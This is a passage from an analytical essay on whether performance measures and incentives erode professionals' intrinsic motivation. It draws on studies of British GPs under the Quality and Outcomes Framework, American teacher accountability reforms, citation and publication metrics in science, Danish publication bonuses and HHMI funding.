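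Cerasoli and colleagues also report "crowding out", but they use the phrase to mean that motivation predicts performance less well, which can happen without any fall in motivation. If a bonus is large enough to make every salesperson hit her target, the keen and the bored will sell the same amount, and motivation will stop predicting sales even though the keen salespeople are as motivated as before.

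| Incentives in the study | Correlation between motivation and performance | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 34 |
| Directly tied to the performance | 0.30 | 27 |
| Only loosely connected with it | 0.45 | 8 |

The pattern depends on comparing 0.30 for direct incentives with 0.45 for loose ones. Studies with direct incentives show no weakening compared with studies without incentives. The loose category also includes some odd cases, such as students who received credit for joining a study and whose performance the researchers measured at the end of term. With eight samples of that kind, the 0.45 figure is uncertain.

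Samples with incentives reported about the same average intrinsic motivation as samples without them (a correlation of 0.06), but among the samples with incentives, motivation was much lower where the incentive was direct. That agrees with the laboratory finding that tangible rewards reduce intrinsic motivation more when people see them as controlling. However, this comparison is between different studies of different people. Employers may use commissions and piece rates mainly for work that people don't enjoy much, which would produce the same pattern even if these incentives had no effect on motivation.

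### Watching people work

Many employers now record keystrokes, calls, locations or screens, often without attaching any bonus to the results. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people on such electronic monitoring. They found no evidence that it improves performance, and monitored workers were more stressed.

Going by these results, the nurse whose hospital logs her work minute by minute is probably under more strain because of the log, and the hospital has little reason to expect it to improve her nursing. But strain is different from demotivation. A nurse who has stopped caring might find the log easier to live with than a colleague who worries that ten minutes with a frightened patient will look like idleness.

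An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions from slack and conscientious workers, as in Falk and Kosfeld's control game. Employers may be quickest to install monitoring in jobs that were already stressful, such as call centres, which would explain part of the link between monitoring and stress.

How employers monitor workers seems to make a difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an earlier version of the analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. These findings support the part of the trust argument about what workers infer from a measure. A hospital that explains why it times patient visits, and times nothing else, gives its nurses less reason to suspect that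 it thinks they are lazy. But attitudes towards monitoring are weak evidence of effort, and employers who monitor openly may also treat their staff better in other ways.

### Why the laboratory results look worse

Deci and his colleagues found moderate losses of interest after rewards in the laboratory, while the Rwandan teachers improved under performance pay. These findings are compatible. They differ partly because laboratory studies usually measure what people do after the reward has stopped, whereas the Rwandan study measured results while the contract was in force. The Haifa study is the only field experiment here that removed the incentive, and lateness did not return to its old level.

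The tasks also differ, because experimenters usually choose ones that people already enjoy. Cerasoli and colleagues cite a survey of 550 employees in various industries, who ranked good wages first among their motivations and interesting work fifth. People in many jobs therefore have less intrinsic motivation to lose. But many people choose teaching partly for its own sake, so the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain the Rwandan result by itself.

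The amount of money seems to matter more. In another experiment described by Gneezy and Rustichini, participants received a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some groups were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, while one group was told nothing about further payment. The group on 0.1 shekels, who could earn at most 5 extra, did worse than both the groups on higher rates and the group with no promise of extra money. That fits the version of the earlier model in which the mere presence of a reward does the damage. The Haifa fine was also small, at less than the price of an hour's babysitting.

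What people have at stake affects where a loss of motivation would show. A volunteer who loses interest in a puzzle stops working on it, and the experimenter can time this. A teacher who loses interest in her job still has to teach, and if her pay depends on results, she has good reason to keep them up. Her loss of interest would appear in work that nobody measures, in her resignation, or only after the bonus ended. One test would be to end the performance contract in half of the Rwandan schools that used it and compare those teachers with colleagues who had earned a fixed wage throughout. This would show whether the contract had been reducing teachers' motivation while it raised their pupils' scores.

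## Doctors and teachers under official performance measures

In April 2016, Scotland stopped paying family doctors for meeting a long list of clinical targets, while England continued to. The payments had begun across the United Kingdom in 2004, so Scottish doctors had worked under them for 12 years, much longer than any of the experiments on rewards lasted. If the payments had been reducing the doctors' intrinsic motivation, the damage had plenty of time to build up and should have become visible once the payments ended.

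### How the framework paid doctors

The scheme is called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Most British family doctors, or GPs, work in small, doctor-owned practices under contract to the National Health Service. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, explain that the framework originally linked up to 25% of GPs' income to 76 clinical indicators and 70 others covering the organisation of care and patients' experience. Most clinical indicators recorded whether a practice had done something, such as measuring blood pressure or prescribing a drug. Only ten recorded a result, such as whether blood pressure was under control.

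Each indicator carried a number of points. For most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it had met the target for 40% of the relevant patients. Above 40%, its points rose with the percentage, up to a limit that varied between indicators. If an indicator was worth 10 points and the limit was 90%, a practice at 65% earned 5 points, because 65% is halfway between 40% and 90%. At the 2007 price of £125 a point, those 5 points were worth £625, before adjustments for the number of patients and how common the disease was. Reaching 75% would have earned the practice another £250, but going from 90% to 100% would have earned it nothing more.

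A practice could earn at most 1,000 points, worth about £31,000 per doctor. Each point had been worth £75 in the first year. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, the rise to £125 increased an average practice's maximum income for the clinical indicators from £41,250 to £68,750.

Doctors had less reason than usual to feel insulted by these targets. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, describe the framework as a bargain in which GPs promised better care and the government promised them more income. Both sides thought the money was necessary because morale was low and practices were struggling to recruit. The indicators usually had wide support in the profession, and doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable. Even if the framework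 did little damage to motivation, a ministry that imposes targets on unwilling staff could still do a lot of harm to theirs.

### Care that earned points and care that didn't

Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care*, examined medical records from 42 English practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. After the framework began, recorded care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not. Between 2005 and 2007, progress stalled for all three diseases. The researchers attributed this to practices nearing the highest level they could reach. By 2007, care that earned no points had worsened for patients with asthma or heart disease. Patients also reported slightly less continuity of care.

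Doran and colleagues looked at unpaid care more closely, using the records of 653,500 patients in 148 practices. They narrowed 428 published indicators of good care to 42, leaving out, for example, any for which the medical evidence had changed substantially in the meantime. The framework paid for 23 of these activities but not the other 19. For each activity, they projected the trend of the three years up to spring 2003 and compared it with what practices later did.

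In the first year of payment, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above their projected levels, and the largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked. Unpaid care showed no overall change. By the third year the picture was less favourable:

| Type of activity | Number | Above trend in year 3 | Below trend in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as checking blood pressure | 17 | 10 | 5 |
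| Paid prescribing | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Unpaid measurement | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Unpaid prescribing | 10 | 1 | 4 |

The measurements that carried no payment ended 5.6% below the projection. They had still improved since the first year of payment, but more slowly than the old trend implied. The framework began everywhere at once, so no practices outside it could show whether that trend would have continued.

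Even if the shortfall is real, it doesn't show why doctors fell behind on unpaid care. Even a devoted GP will leave something out when she has ten minutes with a patient and a screen full of paid tasks. Practices also hired more staff, especially nurses and data-entry clerks, according to *Financial incentives to improve the quality of primary care in the UK*, an early survey of GPs. Total effort therefore probably rose, and a shift of effort toward paid tasks seems a more natural explanation than discouragement.

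The pooled results in the review by Ho and colleagues look worse. Across 72 paid indicators with results at three years, the median was only 0.7 percentage points above trend, while the median for Doran's 19 unpaid activities was 1.9 points below. If practices had merely shifted a fixed amount of effort from unpaid to paid care, paid care should have shown lasting gains. Instead, those gains had almost disappeared while the losses on unpaid care remained, as one would expect if doctors were putting in less effort overall.

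But a straight-line projection sets too high a standard for care that is already good. A practice that improves from 70% to 80% and then 90% can't reach 110%. Ho and colleagues left out the three-year results where the projection passed 100%, but a practice projected to reach 98% has much the same problem. They call the decline in unpaid care a potential "crowding out", meaning that paid care displaced other care, not that doctors' motivation fell.

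Payment sometimes helped patients outside the scheme. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which practices that earned points for recording health risks or advising smokers in one group of patients also did more of this for other groups. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the tasks were complements, because a nurse who has learned to ask diabetic patients about smoking can easily ask other patients too.

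Some of the gains were ordinary closed proxy failure. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower, and closer to the target, than readings taken at other times of the year. The evidence on patients' health is mixed. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by 7.7% for conditions in the framework, relative to comparable admissions, although other health policies may have contributed. Deaths from these conditions did not fall faster than expected from the record of similar countries.

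### Two practices under observation

McDonald, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of financial incentives on clinical autonomy and internal motivation*, observed two English practices over five months to learn whether the framework had changed how staff felt about their work. The participants were 12 GPs, nine nurses, four healthcare assistants and four administrative staff. The payments did not seem to have damaged the GPs' motivation. Most of the GPs did not question the targets, though the nurses expressed more concern.

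In a related article, *Incentives and control in primary health care*, McDonald, Harrison and Checkland (2008) studied two practices and described a division among GPs who were supposed to be equal partners, with some now checking the others' results. Attitudes towards the new contract were largely positive, but there was more discontent in the practice where the checking was closer. This fits the earlier distinction between measuring people's work and controlling them, since both practices had the same national targets but enforced them differently. With such a small sample, though, the difference could easily have had some other cause, such as a domineering partner.

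The nurses' concern may also have been partly about money. GP partners own the practice and share its profits, whereas a salaried nurse could carry out many of the check-ups without receiving any of the reward. Crowding-out theory usually assumes that the person who loses motivation also receives the bonus. A nurse in this position gets the pressure without the bonus, so economists would expect her to be more discouraged than the doctors even if she valued her independence no more than they did.

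In the early survey, 1,035 GPs returned a questionnaire, a response rate of 53%, and researchers interviewed another 20. The GPs predicted that patients' care would become more fragmented, that practices would neglect conditions outside the framework, and that their own internal motivation might suffer. Later records give some support to the first two predictions. The ethnography gives little support to the third, but it took place early in the framework's life, and GPs could have slowly lost interest later.

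GPs' morale fell in later years, and more of them said they intended to leave. Ho and colleagues point out that over the same period GPs' income declined after inflation and recruitment problems returned. More work and less money would give doctors reason to be unhappy even without targets.

### When the payments stopped

In 2014, before Scotland abolished the whole framework, England ended the payments for 12 of the framework's indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, tracked those indicators in 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year. The largest fall, about 62 percentage points, was in recording that a patient with high blood pressure had received advice on matters such as diet and exercise. There was "little change" on six indicators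 that still earned money, according to the doctors' trade paper Pulse.

After this advice stopped earning points, most doctors who had been giving it probably kept doing so but stopped ticking the box within a year. Some may not have given much advice even while they were ticking it.

Scotland abolished the framework to cut bureaucracy and give GPs more time for patients. It went on collecting data on some of the old indicators for three years. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 16 of them with the same indicators in England. After one year, Scotland had fallen significantly behind on 12. After three years it was significantly behind on ten. The size of the gap varied with how the information reaches a patient's record:

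| Indicator | How practices record it | Scotland compared with England after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Foot check for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure under control after a stroke | Staff enter a reading | −16.6 |
| Blood pressure under control in people with hypertension | Staff enter a reading | −13.7 |
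| Blood sugar below the most lenient limit in diabetes | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −5.0 |
| Drug to prevent clots in heart disease | Computer records the prescription | −1.4 (not significant) |

### Recording, payment or motivation

The pattern in the table suggests much of the decline was in recording. If a Scottish GP types a blood pressure reading into her notes instead of the coded field, colleagues can still see it, but the indicator counts it as a missed target. In Scotland, the recorded share of hypertension patients with controlled blood pressure fell from 79.0% in 2013–14 to 65.2% in 2018–19. Doctors could have produced that entire fall by leaving the coded field empty for about one in six of the patients they were treating successfully.

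Morales and colleagues gave most weight to the prescriptions and laboratory results and concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on care. Some of the change in England also seems to have been real. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018), a University of Dundee announcement, reported the researchers' view that falls in measures based on laboratory tests suggested that care itself had changed.

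Even a real fall doesn't necessarily mean a loss of intrinsic motivation. A doctor may do more foot checks when she is paid for them and fewer when she isn't, while caring just as much about her patients' feet throughout. The framework would have damaged her motivation in the lasting way that Bénabou and Tirole describe only if she ended up doing fewer checks than she would have done if nobody had ever paid her for them.

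Ho and colleagues come closest to testing this. For 14 groups of indicators, they had data from both the start and the end of payment. The median indicator was 1.4 percentage points above trend three years after payment began, and 3.9 points below trend three years after it ended. If the two figures are comparable, practices ended up scoring about 2.5 points lower than if the payments had never existed. Alcohol screening in England looks similar. Payments for it from 2008 brought no improvement, but when they stopped in 2015, screening quickly fell below its 2008 level. Ho and colleagues say one possible explanation is that the payments reduced doctors' internal motivation.

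This test is weaker than it looks. Care was already improving in 2004, so the researchers counted only gains beyond the rising trend. Care was stable by the time the payments ended, so they counted any fall in full as a loss. If the earlier improvement would have slowed anyway, the framework's benefit was greater than 1.4 points and the apparent damage is smaller. Recording could also fall below its starting level, because doctors who have spent years filling in boxes may be glad to stop altogether.

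There is also some evidence against a large loss of motivation. In 2013–14, 91.7% of Scottish patients with heart disease had a record of taking a drug to prevent clots. In 2018–19, after three years without payment, the figure was 90.1%. If doctors had come to care only about points, it would probably have fallen further, although renewing an old prescription takes so little effort that even unmotivated doctors might do it.

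Local health officials in Tower Hamlets, a borough in east London, let practices leave the framework without losing money and offered them a scheme that promoted more holistic care instead. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found that 29 of 36 practices accepted, and that the change led to a small but statistically significant reduction in performance on the framework's indicators. Those practices still met most of the old targets, even though they no longer earned anything by doing so. However, they had chosen to leave, so they may have been unusually confident in their own standards, and the new scheme may have rewarded some of the same work.

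Ending a payment can discourage people too. Morales and colleagues cite interviews with health workers in rich and poor countries who thought that withdrawing incentives had harmed motivation. A nurse who learns that foot checks are no longer paid for might conclude that the health service no longer thinks they matter. Her motivation would then fall in 2016 because the payments ended, and a researcher could mistake the fall for damage the payments had done over the previous 12 years.

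Data on care that the framework did not pay for would have been more informative. If the framework had drawn doctors' attention away from this care, or had lowered their motivation only while the payments lasted, the care should have improved in Scotland after 2016. Morales and colleagues had no data on it. Scotland said it was giving doctors more time for patients, but the available records mainly cover the tasks it was freeing them from.

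England has kept the framework. *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality*, a paper published in October 2025, describes how it has developed over time but kept its core design, in which practices earn points for results on published indicators. It has fewer clinical targets and accounts for a smaller share of income than at its peak. According to Ho and colleagues, more recent incentives in England include payments for taking part in national improvement programmes, which do not depend on hitting a narrow target for one disease. They suggest these payments may suit doctors' own motivation better, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

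### Surgeons who read their own results

A published measure can also improve work by appealing to people's existing motives. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, where the state introduced public report cards on their results. Economists would normally expect report cards to work through patients, because surgeons with high death rates have a financial reason to improve if patients avoid them.

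But a surgeon may also learn something from a report card. She sees her own patients die or recover, but she can't easily tell whether another surgeon would have saved more of them. If she learns that her results are worse than they should be, she may try to improve even if she loses no patients. Kolstad separated these two effects by estimating how much the report cards changed demand for each surgeon and how much new information, unrelated to demand, they gave her. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the new information as to profit.

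This result supports the first step of the trust argument, that professionals already want the goal, and counts against any general claim that outside measurement makes them want it less. The surgeons had received information about their competence with no bonus or fine attached, and cognitive evaluation theory predicts that such information does the least harm to motivation. Their motivation need not have increased, since a surgeon who cares as much as before can do better because she now knows how well she is performing.

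Kolstad treated the part of surgeons' response that profit couldn't explain as intrinsic, but he did not ask them why they improved. A surgeon might also worry about her standing among colleagues, or about what her hospital would do if next year's figures were no better. Those are outside pressures of a sort, even though they don't depend on patients' choices. A death rate can also fall because a surgeon turns away the sickest patients, as some did in New York, although report cards usually adjust for how ill patients are when they arrive.

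The report cards and the framework differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that information works and payment doesn't. A heart surgeon's results depend heavily on her own skill, and she already dreads a patient's death. Ticking a box for lifestyle advice has little to do with what a GP went into medicine to achieve. Perhaps a bonus for saving lives would have done no harm in Pennsylvania, and publishing a ranking of doctors by boxes ticked would have annoyed those in Scotland as much as the payments did.

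### Teachers who leave and people who never apply

American teachers came under much stronger pressure than British GPs. Around 2010, many states began to judge individual teachers partly by their pupils' test results, and some made it easier to dismiss teachers who scored badly. In *Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers*, Kraft, Brunner and colleagues (2020) compared states that adopted these reforms in different years. If the reforms deter people from teaching, the number of new teachers should fall in a state around the time of its reform, relative to states that hadn't yet changed their rules.

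They found that fewer people obtained teaching licences after the reforms and that schools had more trouble filling posts, particularly schools that already struggled to attract staff. A study of serving teachers would miss this harm. However, the newly hired teachers were less likely to have attended unselective colleges, so the reforms may have reduced the number of recruits while raising their average academic standard.

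The researchers considered lower job security, satisfaction and autonomy the likely reasons. Only satisfaction and autonomy are very relevant to the trust argument. If a job becomes riskier and the pay stays the same, fewer people will want it, whether or not anyone loves the work. A student who becomes an accountant because teachers now lose their jobs more easily has made a sensible choice about risk. She may not have taken offence, and the measure can't have eroded her enjoyment of teaching, since she never taught.

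The Rwandan experiment found no such deterrent, but its contract offered teachers a chance to earn more, whereas many American teachers risked losing their jobs. Whether teachers stand to gain or lose may matter more for recruitment than the use of test scores itself.

In *Leaving the Teaching Profession*, Shannon Ryan, Nathaniel von der Embse and colleagues (2017) surveyed working teachers in several states about test-based accountability, stress and their plans. Teachers who felt more stress from testing were more likely to intend to leave their school or the profession. This is consistent with the link between electronic monitoring and stress in other jobs. But many people who say they want to quit are still in their jobs a year later. The survey also measured stress and intentions at about the same time, so something else may explain both. For example, a teacher exhausted by a difficult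 class may find tests more stressful and also want to leave.

Washington DC's IMPACT system went further than most. It rated teachers on classroom observations and test results, dismissed those with the lowest rating, and gave those in the next band a year to improve. Teachers with the highest rating could earn large bonuses, and a permanent pay rise if they repeated the result. Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers who scored just above and just below a cut-off. These teachers are nearly identical in quality, since a difference of a point or two is mostly luck, but only those just below the cut-off faced dismissal if they didn't improve.

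The threat of dismissal made low-rated teachers considerably more likely to leave voluntarily. Those who stayed improved their ratings, although the argument from trust implies that such a threat should demotivate people about as much as any measure can. Teachers close to the line for a large pay rise improved too. Some of those who left may well have been demotivated, but they were among the lowest-rated teachers in the city, so their departure could have benefited pupils, depending on who replaced them.

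This result calls for caution because Dee and Wyckoff measured improvement by the IMPACT rating itself, so a teacher who had learned what observers wanted to see would appear to have improved. More importantly, teachers on both sides of the line worked under IMPACT. If the system had made every teacher in the city a little less enthusiastic, the comparison would have missed it, because both groups would have lost the same amount. The study is good evidence that a threat works on the people it targets, but not of whether the whole staff would have been happier, or taught better, without the system.

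Kraft and colleagues studied whole states, so they could detect a general effect of this kind, at least on recruitment. Their result and the one from Washington can both be right, because a city can improve the performance of its current teachers while its state, or the country, makes teaching less attractive to potential recruits. Washington could also draw on applicants from elsewhere, and its top salaries were unusually high. A poorer district that copied only the threats might find fewer people willing to replace the teachers it lost.

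### Who observed the loss of motivation

None of these studies observed a proxy lowering people's motivation and also traced the effect on those people's work.

| Study | Proxy to motivation | Motivation to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | Not observed | Observed unpaid care, but not its cause |
| McDonald and colleagues | Observed in two practices, with little harm to GPs | Not observed |
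| Morales and colleagues | Not observed | Observed recorded care after payments ended, but not its cause |
| Ho and colleagues | Suggested as an explanation | Pooled changes in recorded care, with causes uncertain |
| Kolstad | Assumed that surgeons wanted to do well | Observed results, and inferred the motive from them |
| Kraft and colleagues | Suggested lower satisfaction and autonomy as reasons | Observed the supply of teachers, but not pupils' learning |
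| Ryan, von der Embse and colleagues | Observed stress, which is not the same as lost motivation | Observed plans to leave, but not departures |
| Dee and Wyckoff | Not observed | Observed departures and ratings, but not the motives behind them |

McDonald's findings on worried nurses and Doran's on neglected patients do not together establish that demotivation led to the neglect. The nurses worked in two practices and the patients attended 148, and the practices where staff felt most watched may not have been the ones where care that earned no payment under the framework fell behind. A researcher could have checked by surveying the staff of all 148 practices about their work before the framework began and again three years later, and comparing the answers with the same patient records. If unpaid care had fallen just as far behind in practices where morale stayed steady, the diversion of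 effort to paid care would be enough to explain it.

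## Scientists under publication and citation measures

Doctors and teachers mostly answer to measures set by a government, while scientists answer largely to other scientists, who review their papers, edit the journals, and sit on hiring and grant panels. If a biologist is turned down for a job because her papers appeared in the wrong journals, other biologists usually made that decision. The argument from trust fits scientists less neatly, because it is about an outsider who doubts a professional's judgement. But many people go into research because they love it, so they have plenty of intrinsic motivation to lose.

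### What counts in a research career

Four proxies matter most: how many papers a researcher has published, how often they are cited, the prestige of the journals they appeared in, and how much grant money the researcher has won. A university with 100 applicants for one post can't read everything they have written, so it uses figures like these to decide whose work to read closely.

The usual measure of a journal's prestige is its impact factor, which is roughly the number of citations in one year to articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. It is convenient for judging recent papers, which haven't had time to collect many citations. But it is an average for the whole journal, so a few heavily cited articles can raise the score by which all the others are judged.

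The impact factor also depends on what counts as an article. Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failures in practice*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, pointed out that the database behind the impact factor does not count short commentaries like theirs as full articles. Suppose a main article receives 42 citations and its 20 commentaries receive none. The average is 42 if the commentaries don't count and 2 if they do. If the database started counting them, a journal could have a strong reason to stop publishing commentaries, whatever their value to science.

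Publications also help researchers win grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), its review panels often want a great deal of preliminary evidence, and success typically depends on a long list of the team's accomplishments. The grants then pay for work that leads to more papers.

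Grants themselves can also count in a scientist's favor. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, takes earlier NIH grants as a sign that a candidate can run a laboratory. But Azoulay and his co-authors found that the number of highly cited papers predicted whom HHMI appointed, while the amount of earlier funding did not.

Grant income is the oddest of the four proxies because it measures what research costs instead of what it produces. A mathematician who needs only paper and a library may look less successful than a chemist with an expensive machine. All four have shortcuts of the kind that the rat catchers found in Hanoi:

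| Proxy | What it is supposed to show | A way to raise it without doing better research |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | Productivity | Split one study into several papers |
| Citations | Influence on other researchers | Agree with colleagues to cite one another |
| Journal impact factor | Quality of the journals that accept her work | Add references to the journal's recent articles |
| Grant income | Ability to win support and run a laboratory | Choose expensive projects |

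### Who gains from a higher impact factor

In a commentary, Watve explains why some of these shortcuts are hard to close. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in the past two years, and they receive 300 citations this year, for an impact factor of 3. If authors add two unnecessary references to those articles in each of this year's 50 new papers, the impact factor rises to 4. The journal becomes more prestigious, and the authors get their papers accepted and can list a better journal on their CVs. Reviewers may press authors to cite their work as well. Universities and funders also benefit, because they can point to impressive figures without paying experts to read a candidate's research in depth. Watve uses the term proxy complementarity for situations like this, in which several parties gain from inflating the same proxy and so reinforce one another's dependence on it.

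In Hanoi, the government paid for every farmed rat, so it eventually had good reason to end the scheme. A research funder that benefits from inflated measures has less reason to investigate. But the inflation harms some journals and scientists. A journal that inflates its impact factor takes authors away from its rivals, and a scientist who pads her references may beat an honest competitor to a job. The losers have reason to expose the practice, and researchers have published studies of citation manipulation, some of which Watve cites.

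Publishers profit from the same prestige without taking part in the research. Kapeller and his co-authors report profit margins of 20% to 40% in scientific publishing, well above those in other industries. They attribute these margins to indirect subsidies, copyright, and researchers' willingness to write and review papers without pay. Watve calls this proxy exploitation, because an outside party makes money from a proxy that scientists use among themselves.

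Kapeller and his co-authors also describe how size and prestige attract newcomers. A student has 20 times as many potential readers in a field with 1,000 researchers as in one with 50. If she joins the larger field, it grows and its papers attract more citations. Universities use citations to evaluate people, departments and journals, which makes the large field still more visible to the next student. A small field may find it hard to recruit anyone, even if it has a promising idea.

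Their remaining example is the "third mission" of universities, which is to help society, in addition to teaching and research. Evaluators often measure it by counting researchers' public appearances or citations in policy documents. These counts show that a researcher had an audience but not that she did any good, since harmful ideas can also attract a huge audience, as eugenics did in the 1920s.

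In their reply, John and colleagues classify these cases as follows:

| Case | Type of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers profit from journal prestige | Open | Profit was never aimed at advancing knowledge, and scientists' pursuit of a proxy did not cause the mismatch |
| Evaluators count public appearances as benefit to society | Open | The count may simply miss what society needs |
| Authors and journals inflate impact factors | Closed | Their efforts to raise the measure make it less informative |
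| Size and prestige draw newcomers into established fields | Closed | The newcomers increase the size that attracted them, at the expense of diverse and disruptive work |

The two open cases could also become closed. Kapeller and his co-authors suggest that mergers among publishers might push profits up further, and that scientists who want public attention might become less careful about what they say. The last case in the table is less clear than the reply implies. A field may be large because it has good problems and good equipment, in which case newcomers are right to join it. The case is a failure only if the field's size draws people away from better work elsewhere. That is hard to establish, since nobody knows what the small field would have discovered with more people.

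Watve gives type 2 diabetes as an example of a field where researchers mistake publications and grants for progress. He says they have published and spent a huge amount without preventing or curing the disease or reducing deaths, yet still receive lifetime achievement awards. Many diabetes researchers would dispute this. Even if he is right about the lack of progress, the disease may just be very difficult to treat.

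None of these cases shows that scientists care less about their work. An author who adds two pointless references may love her research and see them as a requirement for publishing it. A student who joins a large field for the job prospects may end up with work she finds less interesting, but the proxy changed her choice of field without reducing an enthusiasm she already had. The publishers' profits are even some evidence that scientists' goodwill has survived, because publishers can still rely on them to review papers. Reviewing is unmeasured work that takes time and adds little to a CV, so it would probably be one of the first things scientists gave up if metrics had badly damaged their goodwill. Some researchers may review papers for other reasons, however, such as staying on good terms with an editor.

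### Bonuses for journal articles in Denmark

Denmark offers more direct evidence on motivation. Until 2000, position and seniority alone determined a Danish researcher's salary. Around 2001, research institutions began to negotiate local pay agreements, some with bonuses for publications. Andersen and Pallesen, in *Academic (economic) woman*, studied 162 institutions, made up of government research institutes and parts of ten universities. They rated the agreements from 1 (no publication incentive) to 5 (an automatic payment for each publication). One agreement rated 5 paid 7,000 kroner, about €950, for an article in an international peer-reviewed journal.

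People at two institutions with the same bonus might view it very differently, so the researchers surveyed shop stewards, the union representatives whom staff elect. They asked the stewards whether bonuses were a sign of appreciation, a "pat on the shoulder" for the individual researcher, or a device for management control, rating each description separately. They combined the answers into a score from 1 (controlling) to 5 (supportive). The score is based on Bruno Frey's version of crowding out, which, like cognitive evaluation theory, predicts opposite effects for supportive and controlling incentives.

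Andersen and Pallesen had already reported in 2008 that the effect of the bonuses depended strongly on how researchers saw them. The later paper looks mainly at gender, but it includes estimates that show the size of the difference. In the version that omits the share of women at each institution, a step up the incentive scale changes the growth in journal articles between 2000 and 2005 by −0.600 + 0.211 × the perception score. That gives:

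| How staff saw the bonuses | Change in article growth for each step up the incentive scale (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (controlling) | −39 |
| 2 | −18 |
| 3 | +3 |
| 4 | +24 |
| 5 (supportive) | +46 |

The effect changes from harmful to helpful at a score of about 2.8. The average score was 3.55, so the estimated effect at a typical institution is mildly positive.

The negative figures are striking because the bonuses rewarded articles. In the earlier algebra, a bonus still raised effort on the rewarded task when crowding out was moderate, so these estimates, if right, point to a severe loss of motivation at the institutions that resented the bonuses most.

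This evidence has several limitations. Only 72 of the 162 institutions had complete data for this analysis. Only nine had strong or very strong incentives, so the estimates for large bonuses rest on very few cases. The researchers also measured attitudes in 2006, after the publications they were trying to explain. Staff who had published a lot and collected the bonuses had good reason to call them supportive, so success may have caused the favourable attitudes. A shop steward may also describe her colleagues' feelings inaccurately, especially if she negotiated the agreement herself.

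Overall, the number of articles grew at a similar rate at institutions with noticeable bonuses and at those with little or no incentive. Supportive and controlling bonuses may have had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out, as Frey's theory would suggest, or most of the bonuses may have been too small to matter.

Stronger incentives were associated with faster growth in the number of articles at institutions that employed more women, which may help explain why some bonuses worked. Andersen and Pallesen suggest that a modest bonus might make up for a lack of recognition from managers or colleagues. If so, researchers responded more to the recognition than to the money. But the data cover institutions rather than individuals, so we can't tell whether the women wrote the extra articles.

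In a later study of Danish university departments, Mouritzen and Opstrup found that a relatively large share of academics did not know their department had an incentive system, so it could not have encouraged or insulted them. Of the department heads surveyed, only 30% agreed that it was a good idea to pay researchers for publishing in certain journals, while 54% disagreed. A department head who dislikes a bonus scheme may apply it so gently that nobody feels controlled.

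### Funding that tolerates early failure

The Danish bonuses added a reward for publishing, whereas HHMI gives scientists several years in which a lack of results does them little harm. In a 2011 study in the RAND Journal of Economics, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists with HHMI appointments to similar scientists who relied on NIH grants.

An NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project. An HHMI appointment lasts five years, is typically renewed at least once, and lets the scientist change direction whenever she likes. The first review is lenient. About 15% of scientists lost their appointment then, compared with 28% of the remainder at the second review. A scientist's performance predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first. Those who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

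HHMI still judges people partly by their papers, but it limits how many they can submit for review. Its scientists published 29 articles on average in their first five years, and the review considers only the five they regard as their best. Splitting one study into three papers therefore gains them little, whereas an NIH applicant may benefit from a longer list.

The researchers compared the HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same fields and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They adjusted for earlier publications and other differences. The final sample had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others. An HHMI appointment raised the number of publications by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and a clear gap opened only after four or five. A scientist whose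 funding depended on a three-year review might have lost that funding before the benefit appeared.

The HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before the appointment. These extra failures look more like the result of taking risks than of HHMI simply being good at spotting future stars, which would explain only the extra successes. The scientists' topics also changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

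The study bears mainly on scientists' freedom to take risks, rather than on whether strict measures demotivate them and relaxed ones restore their enthusiasm. A scientist with a three-year grant may avoid a risky project because failure could close her laboratory, even though she is as keen as ever. Her love of research may make her more cautious, because she could lose the chance to do it. In Gustavo Manso's model, which underlies the study, people explore new ideas when they can fail early without losing their jobs and are rewarded for long-term success, and neither condition requires a change in intrinsic motivation.

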